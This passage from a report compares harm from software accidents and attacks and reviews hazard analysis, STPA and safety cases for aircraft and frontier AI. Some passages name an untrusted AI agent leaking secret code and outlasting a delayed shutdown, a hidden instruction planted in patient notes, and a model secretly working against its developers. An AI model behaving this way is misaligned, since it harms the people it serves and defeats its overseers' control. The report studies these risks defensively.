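Attackers also try to stay hidden, and victims may never find out why a system failed. About a quarter of the incidents from 2025 in ENISA's all-sector register (473) have an unknown cause, and some of these may be attacks. But organisations conceal accidents too, as the makers of medical devices did, and a fault that staff fix within minutes may never appear in a public record. Nobody has measured whether accidents or attacks go unrecorded more often.

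### Deaths

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1994) estimated in *Computer-related accidental death* that computer-related accidents had killed about 1,100 people worldwide by the end of 1992, give or take 1,000. The range is wide because the computer's part in some of the deadliest cases is open to dispute, and because many small accidents, particularly in factories, never become public.

MacKenzie attributed about 4% of the deaths to physical causes, such as electrical interference, and about 3% to software error. More than 90% involved human-computer interaction, meaning that people misread, misused or misunderstood a system, often because of its design. The 3% attributed to software error is only about 30 deaths, most of them the soldiers who died at Dhahran. MacKenzie suggested that this number was low because fear of software errors had made engineers careful with the most dangerous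 systems.

In *Software-Related Fatal Failures*, Sycofyllos and Enoiu (2021) collected 73 fatal cases from 1978 to 2014, mainly from reports Neumann published in *Software Engineering Notes*. They assigned each case a probable main cause (physical, software, both together, or the interaction between user and software) or recorded that they knew too little to assign one. They also graded the evidence as good, poor or controversial.

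They caution that software was a crucial factor in these accidents but not necessarily the only cause, and that the collection is incomplete. It averages two cases a year worldwide, so it has almost certainly missed many. It also inherits the bias of Neumann's catalogue towards cases that readers found interesting. It ends in 2014, so it excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, whose 346 deaths equal almost a third of MacKenzie's total.

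A few disasters account for most of the deaths, as they do for most of the user hours. The magazine eWeek listed five fatal software-related accidents between 1997 and 2003, with 238 deaths in all. Of these, 225 were in the crash of a Korean airliner, which a radar warning system might have prevented if it had worked properly. eWeek counted three deaths from the 2003 blackout, while Anderson and Bell estimated statistically that about 90 people died in New York City alone. Case lists include only deaths that someone has traced to a failure, so they miss people who died because an ambulance came late or the air conditioning stopped, whose deaths show up only in statistical studies.

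The same difficulty affects deaths from attacks, which neither MacKenzie nor Sycofyllos and Enoiu tried to count. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a blood test, during a ransomware attack on its laboratory supplier the year before, had contributed to a patient's death. Such confirmed cases are very rare, but McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in 2023, from American insurance records, that ransomware attacks on hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. They compared patients in hospital when an attack began with similar patients at other times and places. On the available evidence, accidents have still killed far more people than attacks, mostly in air crashes, but counting only confirmed cases would exaggerate the difference.

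### Money

The best-known estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed millions of computers, is $5.4 billion. Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and insures against their failure, modelled the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, rather than taking them from the companies' accounts. The estimate leaves out smaller firms, most public bodies and nearly all losses outside the United States. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million.

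NotPetya probably cost more. In June 2017 attackers hid this destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The usual estimate of more than $10 billion in losses worldwide comes from a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. The White House did not publish its method. Merck, FedEx, Maersk and a few other large victims announced losses that add up to a little over $2 billion, so outsiders cannot check most of the total.

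WannaCry, the attack that disrupted English hospitals a month earlier, has the weakest loss estimate of the three. Within days of the attack, the risk-modelling company Cyence projected losses of $4 billion, mainly from interrupted business, while other analysts expected hundreds of millions. Estimates for the National Health Service in England also vary with the method used. The British government estimated a cost of £92 million, mostly for computer repairs and support after the attack, with about £19 million for lost patient care. Researchers who compared hospital records with normal activity valued the care lost at infected hospitals at £5.9 million.

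These figures are not enough to determine whether the worst accident or the worst attack has cost more, because the CrowdStrike estimate covers one group of companies in one country and the NotPetya estimate covers the world. If losses elsewhere matched those of the large American companies, the two events would have cost about the same. Both spread through a trusted software update. An attacker with control of CrowdStrike's update system could have reached the same machines and erased them. Recovery would then have been much harder than deleting one file.

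It is also debatable how much of NotPetya's damage its makers intended. They were aiming at Ukraine, but the program even reached companies in Russia. This report still counts the losses as attack losses because someone released the program to destroy data, but much of the damage may have come from its makers' poor control over its spread.

### Harm from AI systems

AI has no equivalent of the telecom register. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collects press reports of harm or near misses involving AI, and by late 2025 it held more than 1,200 incidents. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a CSET study, Hoffmann (2025) sorted a random sample of 200 of them by how the harm came about.

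Hoffmann distinguishes three ways people intentionally cause harm involving AI. They may design a system to do harm, as with apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent. They may misuse a system built for other purposes, as state-backed hackers did when they used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails. They may also attack the AI system itself. Unintentional harm can come from an AI error or bias, from a failure by the people who oversee the system, or from what Hoffmann calls integration harm, in which the system does its job but harms people in the setting where it is used. Scheduling software at Starbucks, for example, saved the company money but left staff with erratic hours and incomes.

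AI failures were the most common route to harm, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. Most incidents were unintentional, but at least a quarter were deliberate. In 48 cases, Hoffmann could tell that someone meant harm but not whether they had misused an ordinary system or used one built to cause harm.

Hoffmann assumed that harm was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise, which raises the share of accidents. The database's reliance on journalists lowers that share, because they have lately paid much attention to the misuse of generative AI and little to harms like the Starbucks schedules. Hoffmann's intentional class is also wider than attacks in the usual sense, since it includes online shops accused of rigging search results in favour of their own products.

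The counts are also not weighted by harm. One entry may describe a single wrong decision, while another covers many victims. The sample therefore moderately supports the view that most publicly reported AI harm is unintentional, but it does not support a ranking by severity.

### How rare, large losses affect the comparison

Suppose 95 accidents each cause 1 unit of harm and 5 attacks each cause 30. The accidents cause 95 units in total and the attacks 150, so accidents make up 95% of the events but only 39% of the harm (95 ÷ 245). With these counts, attacks cause more total harm whenever the average attack causes more than 19 times as much as the average accident (95 ÷ 5).

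In the 2024 telecom record, there were about 11.5 accidents for every malicious action, so the average malicious action would have had to cause 11.5 times as much harm as the average accident for the totals to match, but it caused only about 1.4 times as much. In the all-sector register for 2022, there were only 3.2 other incidents for each malicious action, and the average malicious action caused about 3.4 times as much harm as the average other incident, so malicious actions caused slightly more harm in total.

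When losses are heavy-tailed, a single event can reverse such results. If one of the 95 accidents in the example causes 200 units of harm instead of 1, accidents account for 66% of the total.

The share of total harm that comes from the largest events depends on how quickly events become rarer as they grow larger. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found in 2010 that when organisations lost personal data, incidents at least ten times as large were only about five times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size then adds about twice as much to the total as the step below it (10 ÷ 5), so most of the harm comes from the few largest events. The average also never settles, because eventually a new event exceeds all the earlier ones combined. In practice losses cannot grow without limit, but a record may have to run for decades before it includes events near the limit. Outages may follow a different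 pattern from data losses, though the jumps in the European figures suggest that they too have a heavy tail.

The claim that accidents are more common than attacks is therefore well supported for outages. Accidents have outnumbered attacks in the telecom record every year since 2012, by a margin too large for changes in reporting to explain. The evidence is much weaker for computer incidents in general, because attacks that steal data cause no outage and the all-sector count has recently shifted towards attacks for reasons nobody has established.

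The claim about harm holds for recorded deaths and lost telecom service. It remains undecided for financial losses, because one attack and one accident of similar size dominate the comparison and neither estimate is precise. Past totals are a poor guide to the forecast of whether an accident or an attack would cause harm larger than any recorded here. None of these records includes an event that killed thousands of people or shut down a country's essential services for weeks, and the largest losses in them come from a few events that earlier years gave no reason to expect.

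## Hazard analysis and safety cases, from aircraft to frontier AI

Records of past losses are little help in predicting a new kind of accident. Engineers who design aircraft, trains and missiles therefore do a hazard analysis, searching each design for ways it could cause harm before anyone uses it. In some industries a company must also write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers now propose both for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

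### Fault trees and failure modes analysis

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The analyst puts the event to be prevented at the top of a diagram, then works down through its possible causes, joining them with "and" or "or".

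Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks on its own, change its live database of patient records. The hospital will permanently lose records if the agent or a member of staff deletes them by mistake and the backup is unusable. Say that in a given year the chance of such a mistake is 2% for the agent and 1% for the staff, and the chance of an unusable backup is 5%. If these events are independent, the chance of permanent loss is about 0.15% ((2% + 1%) × 5%). The fault tree also shows that a better backup would help against both kinds of mistake.

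In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through the system part by part and trace the effects of each possible failure. For example, the hospital's backup disk might fill up, so that new backups stop without anyone noticing. Analysts usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) note in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* that FMEA considers only one cause at a time. Engineers often add a fault tree to cover combinations of causes.

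Both methods assume that harm begins with a failure that sets off a chain of events. A quantitative fault tree also needs a probability for each event, and its result is misleading if the analyst overlooks a common cause. For example, if the agent's password also opens the backup store, the chance of permanent loss could be around 2%, and nothing in the method would reveal the shared password.

Software is also difficult to analyse because it can do harm while working as designed, as it did on the Boeing 737 MAX. A software variant of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) counts incorrect behaviour as a kind of failure, but the analyst still has to anticipate the behaviour.

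### Leveson's accident model

Leveson proposed a different account of why accidents happen, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a system is safe as long as a controller keeps its behaviour within certain limits, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate. The controller may be a person, a program or an organisation. It sends commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the result.

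*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to change the system, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. Leveson holds that accidents often happen because the controller's model does not match the system's actual state. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler, for instance, repeated a massive overdose because the display showed an underdose. The same reasoning applies at higher levels, where a regulator controls a company through rules and observes it through inspections and reports.

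An investigator can describe almost any accident afterwards as a failure of control, so the model is hard to disprove. Its practical value depends on whether analyses based on it find dangers that other methods miss.

### STPA, worked through one example

That analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and the standard guide to it is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The hospital's database agent can illustrate all four steps of the method.

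The analyst first defines the losses that the hospital wants to avoid, such as harm to a patient from wrong treatment or the permanent loss of medical records. The analyst then defines the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as a doctor working from an incomplete record or the only copy of a record disappearing. Reversing each hazard gives a safety rule, such as "the agent must not destroy the only copy of a record".

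The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. Staff send the agent requests, such as "merge the duplicate patient records". The agent sends commands to the database, which returns a message about each one. An engineer can pause the agent and sees a log of its work. Arrows for commands point down and arrows for feedback point up, so a missing arrow is easy to spot. For example, the diagram would show if the engineer had no way to see which patients' records the agent is changing.

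Third, the analyst takes each command in turn and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four possibilities. For the command to delete a duplicate record, they might look like this:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent leaves a duplicate that lacks a new penicillin allergy, and a doctor prescribes from it |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The agent deletes the record of a different patient with the same name and date of birth |
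| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a duplicate before copying its test results into the record that remains |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A bulk deletion runs on past the duplicates and removes current records |

The last step is to find scenarios that would lead to each unsafe command. The agent might delete the wrong patient's record because it matched names and dates of birth but not hospital numbers. It might treat the live database as a test copy because the two look alike. The database might correctly report that it has deleted 212 records without showing whose they were, and the engineer, seeing only that number, might have no reason to step in. Every part works as designed in these scenarios, so an analyst looking for broken parts could easily miss them. STPA also covers commands that don't have the intended effect, for instance if the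 engineer pauses the agent but the database continues with deletions already in its queue.

Each scenario suggests a requirement. The database could keep deleted records for thirty days in a holding area that only a separate account could empty. A bulk deletion could require a member of staff to approve a list of names first. The engineer's pause button could withdraw the agent's access at the database, so that the button would work whatever the agent did.

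Some scenarios may involve an attacker who, for example, hides an instruction in a patient's notes for the agent to follow. The holding area would protect the records from an accident or an attack, unless the attacker also got into the separate account. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) avoids the word "accident" so that the analysis can also cover deliberate misuse. The aircraft maker Embraer and its research partners used STPA to examine the safety and security of a flight management system. Embraer then won acceptance for STPA as an alternative way to meet aviation security standards, according to *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024).

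### Comparisons of STPA with older methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared the three methods in an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used every method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. For each task, the students had two hours of training and then up to two hours to agree on a list of safety requirements for the software.

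| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

The students listed about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA but took 23% longer, so the difference in output per minute was only about 10%. The three figures in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that they show only each method's share of the combined list. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call them "recall", which normally means the share of everything there was to find, but nobody knows how many requirements a perfect analysis would have produced. The count also gives a trivial requirement the same weight as a vital one. The comparison rests on nine group reports, three for each method, by students with little experience of safety analysis, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner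 acknowledge that professionals might perform differently.

Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA to a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond, and compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system. FMEA identified 21 hazards and STPA 22, but eight of the FMEA hazards were not on the STPA list. The two methods did about equally well on software errors, where STPA is supposed to have an advantage. STPA gave more detailed causes, particularly for late or missing messages between parts. Neither method identified a hazard from human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do with this system. Together they found 30 distinct hazards, which supports using both methods more than replacing one with the other.

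Evidence from aviation is more favourable. Some aircraft have a protection system that shuts down an engine if it sticks at high thrust on the ground, where it could push the aircraft off the runway. A shutdown command in flight could leave the aircraft without power. Work at the engine maker Rolls-Royce, published in 2014, applied STPA to such a system after engineers had designed it, reviewed it by the usual methods and flown it for two years. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the analysis found a potentially catastrophic common-cause failure and thirty other causes of unsafe behaviour, and several late design changes followed.

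Meanwhile, similar systems were installed in other aircraft after being checked only by standard methods. vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, report that in 2016 and again in 2018, such a system wrongly shut down both engines of an aircraft. Neither event caused an accident. In 2018 the aircraft landed but was stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines, and mechanics found that no part had failed. The flaws, and the corrections made after the 2018 event, matched those identified in the earlier STPA.

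The FAA then sponsored a wider evaluation by about twenty specialists from American, European and Brazilian regulators, NASA and the UN's aviation agency. They learned STPA, applied it to systems that regulators had already approved, and only then saw records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service. They found several serious flaws, including an interaction between three working systems that would shut down both engines if a pilot moved the thrust levers unusually fast in certain conditions.

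In a survey at the end, 87% of the specialists thought that safety assessments should include STPA. Asked whether STPA would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% did not answer. These percentages match 11, 1 and 4 people out of 16. Some of those who did not answer may have missed the discussion of the 737 MAX, which ran longer than planned.

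The engine events are better evidence than the survey because the analysis preceded the shutdowns. But John Thomas, the FAA report's lead author, also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and John Van Houdt was one of the FAA officials who sponsored the project. A second examination of an approved system may also find something new, whatever the method. Thomas and Van Houdt partly answer this objection by reporting that other teams given the Rolls-Royce system consistently found its flaws with STPA, while teams using standard methods overlooked them. Their source is an earlier presentation by Thomas. It would also help to know how many dangers on such lists never occur, because a long enough list will match some later event by chance.

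Software companies have less experience with the method. Mylius cites a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Google's account, which Thomas co-wrote, concluded in hindsight that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

All these comparisons count hazards, requirements or opinions. None measures accidents avoided, which would be very hard to do in aviation because crashes are so rare. The evidence therefore supports using STPA to find hazards that come from software and from interactions between parts that are each working correctly, but it does not show that organisations using STPA have fewer accidents.

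### Safety cases and the Nimrod Review

A safety case sets out why the safeguards against the listed hazards are good enough, which the list alone does not show. It consists of a claim, an argument for it, and evidence for each step. The hospital might claim that its agent cannot cause the permanent loss of a patient's record. It could argue that every deletion goes through the holding area, that only one account can empty that area, and that the agent cannot use that account. The evidence would include tests of the agent's access and a trial in which staff restored deleted records. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for instance by pointing out that the trial restored ten records when a bulk deletion might remove a million.

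Mylius describes how to build such a case from an STPA. The analyst starts with the claim that the system is safe to use in a stated setting, then argues that the hospital, or whoever runs the system, has prevented each loss by preventing each hazard. The argument continues down through the unsafe commands to the scenarios behind them, and the analyst lists evidence of a safeguard beside each scenario. If the system changes, the analyst can trace which parts of the argument no longer hold.

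The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Although it happened in a war zone, the fire was an accident. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech by the judge Charles Haddon-Cave, explains that fuel had leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

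Haddon-Cave had earlier led the inquiry into the loss and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. This took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review that appear in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers.

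Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the explanation that those involved treated the safety case as a "tick-box" exercise because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after thirty years of successful flying. BAE Systems left many hazards marked "Open" or "Unclassified", some with only a vague recommendation for further work. At meetings in 2004 it gave its customer and QinetiQ the impression that the job was complete, according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

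Critics see a general weakness in safety cases, because the person writing one sets out to show that a system is safe, whereas hazard analysts look for ways it could do harm. The writer also often works for a company that needs the system to be found safe. The regulators in the FAA evaluation described a similar problem with incentives, observing that a company has little reason to report new flaws it finds with an optional method, because doing so could delay its approval.

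Haddon-Cave's review found that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. It did not conclude that the idea of a safety case was at fault. The review made this judgement with hindsight, but the Ministry was paying for the safety case to find such dangers. Mylius draws on the review to advise keeping the analysis focused on action, so that each danger leads to a safeguard and not just to more documentation.

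The Nimrod safety case failed even though the project had an independent adviser, a common remedy for bias, and its documents clearly marked many hazards as open. Independent review and a clear structure help only if a reviewer reads the details and has the power to refuse approval. We also cannot tell from one disaster how often safety cases fail, especially since no inquiry follows when a good one prevents an accident.

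### System safety applied to AI

Dobbe draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work and criticises AI safety research for neglecting them. The main example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dobbe says concentrates on the technical parts of a system, such as its objective and data, and pays too little attention to how people use it. Some of the lessons concern blame and openness within organisations, while others apply directly to design, particularly Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety.

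One of Dobbe's cases is a crash in Florida in May 2016 that killed the driver of a Tesla. The car was on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when it hit a lorry crossing the road. American investigators found that Autopilot could not recognise a lorry crossing its path and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe's remedy is a limit on the whole system. Either the car must be able to detect crossing vehicles, or the company must restrict Autopilot to places where failing to detect them cannot lead to danger.

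In a second case, Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud in claiming childcare benefits, and a system that classified people by risk played a part. Many families fell into debt and some lost their homes, though nothing had crashed or obviously malfunctioned. Dobbe argues that the authorities had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family, and so had no safeguard against that harm. An analysis that started from losses to the families, as STPA would, could have prompted the authorities to consider this harm before anyone used the system.

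Frontier AI developers have published safety frameworks that state what precautions they will take once a model reaches certain capabilities. Mylius reviewed these frameworks in 2025 and found that they mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius then tried STPA on a hypothetical case in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research without knowing whether the agent can be trusted, and the agent might leak secret code.

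The trial began with 18 hazards and traced four unsafe commands to their causes. One was a shutdown order that came too late. In that scenario, managers wanted to finish an important project, and the security staff lacked the authority to overrule them. Another was a command to clear the agent's memory, which failed because of a bug, and nothing checked whether it had worked. Similarly, in 2003 nothing warned FirstEnergy's operators that their alarm program had stopped.

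Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for the same scenario, though they did not mean it to be complete. The STPA made explicit several causes that a fuller version would need to address, but Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have revealed them too. The trial therefore supports using some structured method more than it supports STPA in particular. It also did not involve a real company's system.

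Opinions differ on how much skill STPA demands. Mylius suggests that a company could start with one or two people and that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a project needs a facilitator, who typically needs years of experience on large STPA projects. AI companies have few such people. Mylius also expects language models to take over part of the work, since STPA breaks it into small, well-defined questions. This automation could produce many more scenarios, but someone would still have to judge which ones matter.

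### Safety cases for frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

Safety cases have become more prominent in AI policy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper from a British doctoral training centre for safe AI, notes that they now appear in the safety policies of leading developers. They also appear in two international documents, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities and the International AI Safety Report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a similar commitment under another name. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to explain why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable, and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold.

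Much of the published research still consists of "sketches", which show what a safety case might look like for an imagined system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* builds on these sketches but proposes reworking them with methods from industries that have long written safety cases. Its worked example applies these methods, which were developed to prevent accidents, to misuse and misalignment. It covers the danger that a model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the danger that a model might only appear to share its developers' aims.

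The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mylius cites, thinks companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high confidence, because it is hard to secure models well enough and to rule out that a model is secretly working against its developers. Mylius replies that a company releasing a model without such confidence would still benefit from a thorough hazard analysis, because it would better understand the risks it was taking.

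### Where the methods strain

An engine protection system has a narrow job, so engineers can specify when it should shut an engine down. Nobody can write an equally complete specification for a general AI assistant. STPA partly avoids this problem because it requires only a statement of what must never happen, but some of those outcomes are hard to define. A hospital can test whether an agent is able to destroy the only copy of a record. Testing whether an assistant will ever give a patient dangerously misleading advice is much harder, because people would first have to agree on what counts as dangerously misleading.

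In the fourth step of STPA, analysts identify why a controller would issue an unsafe command. For the engine system, they could see from the design that the software could wrongly treat an aircraft in flight as being on the ground. An AI model learns its behaviour from data, so its developers have no such design to work from and are likely to miss some scenarios. Test results are also weaker evidence, since the model may behave differently with unfamiliar inputs and the results may not be valid for a new version.

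One response is to assume that the model may produce any output and to put the limits outside it. Dobbe similarly argues that engineers should expect AI models to fail and should examine the safeguards that take over when they do. The hospital's holding area is one such limit, since it protects the records whatever the reason for a deletion. Outside limits work best when a model acts through a few commands that engineers can restrict. They are less useful when the harm lies in what the model writes, or when an agent can write its own programs and so has no fixed list of commands.

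General-purpose models also have too many uses for anyone to list in advance. A hospital, a bank and a lonely teenager may all use the same model, but the losses that matter to each are different. Gabriel and colleagues observe that existing evaluations focus on the model alone and so may miss problems that arise from its interactions with users. Mylius suggests giving priority to the few threats that could do the most damage. This is sensible when time is short, but it limits the analysis to dangers that someone has already thought of.

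A safety case for a frontier model also cannot include a figure like the 0.15% in the hospital's fault tree, because there is too little experience to estimate the probabilities. Mylius thinks expert judgement may be the best available substitute where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. Developers can use a safety case to show that they have a safeguard for every scenario on their list, but not to show how likely the remaining scenarios are or whether an accident or an attack is more likely to cause one.

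## What experiments and failure studies show about building reliable software

For the most critical systems, running software millions of times and counting the failures is not enough to measure its reliability, though the ability to do this might make ordinary software seem easier to measure than a frontier AI model. Developers have therefore tried writing several versions of the same program, proving mathematically that it has certain properties, and releasing changes slowly enough to withdraw them.

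### How much testing can show

Aircraft designers commonly require that a critical system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. Nobody can confirm such a rate by running the system, because the test would take too long. If a program fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a billion, testers need a failure-free run so long that a program with exactly that rate would complete it only 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, λt has to be about 3, so t is about 3 billion hours.

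| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one computer | Time on 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) described this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and looked for ways around it. One way is to extrapolate from the debugging record. In an earlier experiment, the chance that one program would fail on a given input was 98% after programmers had removed one bug and under 0.1% after six. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough once they had removed 23. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last, and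 testers running the program at normal speed could expect to wait hundreds of thousands of years for the 23rd to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If all we know about a program is that it has run for a year without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another year without failing. A much stronger claim requires another kind of evidence.

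Systems that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that for a system that handles one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would cover the required span. They set such cases aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore, writing from a British defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), argued that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Ashmore agreed that quantifying reliability would not be practical in every case.

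A large fleet accumulates far more operating hours than a laboratory, but only after people have begun to depend on it. If a program had run unchanged and without failing through the older Boeing 737s' 240 million flight hours, that record would have shown, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in 80 million hours. That limit is still more than ten times the target rate.

Butler and Finelli warned that without a major change in methods, disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". That forecast was wrong for aviation, the industry they knew best, where airliner crashes have since become rarer per flight. Their arithmetic still holds, though, and aircraft makers evidently achieved more reliability than they could demonstrate in advance. This record is reassuring about aviation, but it doesn't give the maker of a new kind of system a way to show that the system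 will be as reliable.

The calculation also assumes that test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. An attacker looks for the one input in a billion that random tests would almost certainly miss.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

If nobody can show that one program is reliable enough, an obvious remedy is to combine several. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, two or more will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. The Airbus A310 used a pair of separately written programs to control its flaps and slats, and Swedish railways used pairs to control signals around Gothenburg.

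*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program took in simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students debugged their own work, and each program then had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared 241 results from each run with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

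The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of the cases. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases, and three or more on fewer than one. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, and three or more on 704. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

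About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be 180 degrees but forgot that it could also be zero. The students who made the same mistakes were often at different universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others had made. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately tend to make mistakes in the same parts.

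Voting still helped. A majority of three programs failed on about 1 case in 25,000, compared with about 1 in 1,400 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 1 in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about forty.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avižienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), dismissed the work as a "casual programming process" by "classroom programmers". He and his former students argued that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults, and that their own six-version experiment had found few faults in common. Knight and Leveson (1990), in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs were more reliable than those in any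 UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that UCLA had counted identical faults but never tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are different.

Their reply was partisan, but it cited a second experiment. A NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. Voting by three programs cut the failure rate in that experiment from 0.6% to 0.02%. Both experiments used short programs, so neither can show how strongly failures would be linked in airliner software. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the matter debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

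More experiments of this kind can't justify assuming independence in critical systems. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, any two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely reveal no joint failures, and the testers will believe the system is several hundred times safer than it is.

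### Mistakes that language models share

The main practical objection to N-version programming was its cost, which AI has largely removed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun using language models to write many versions of the same program. Some developers also have one model check another's work. The benefit of both methods depends on how often the models fail on the same cases.

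Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made strongly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, and that a model used as a judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it.

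Some of this correlation may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, every good model will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, which makes the best models look especially alike. Multiple-choice questions are also quite different from programming, and the models in both studies are well behind those in use in late 2026. The studies are good evidence against treating a second model as an independent check, but they don't show how much protection a second model does provide. Measuring that would take something like the Knight and Leveson experiment with current models and realistic programs.

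### What causes the failures

Voting among versions doesn't help when the specification is wrong, because every version follows it. Leveson and Turner believed that mistakes in requirements cause most computer-related accidents but gave no count, though two other studies did.
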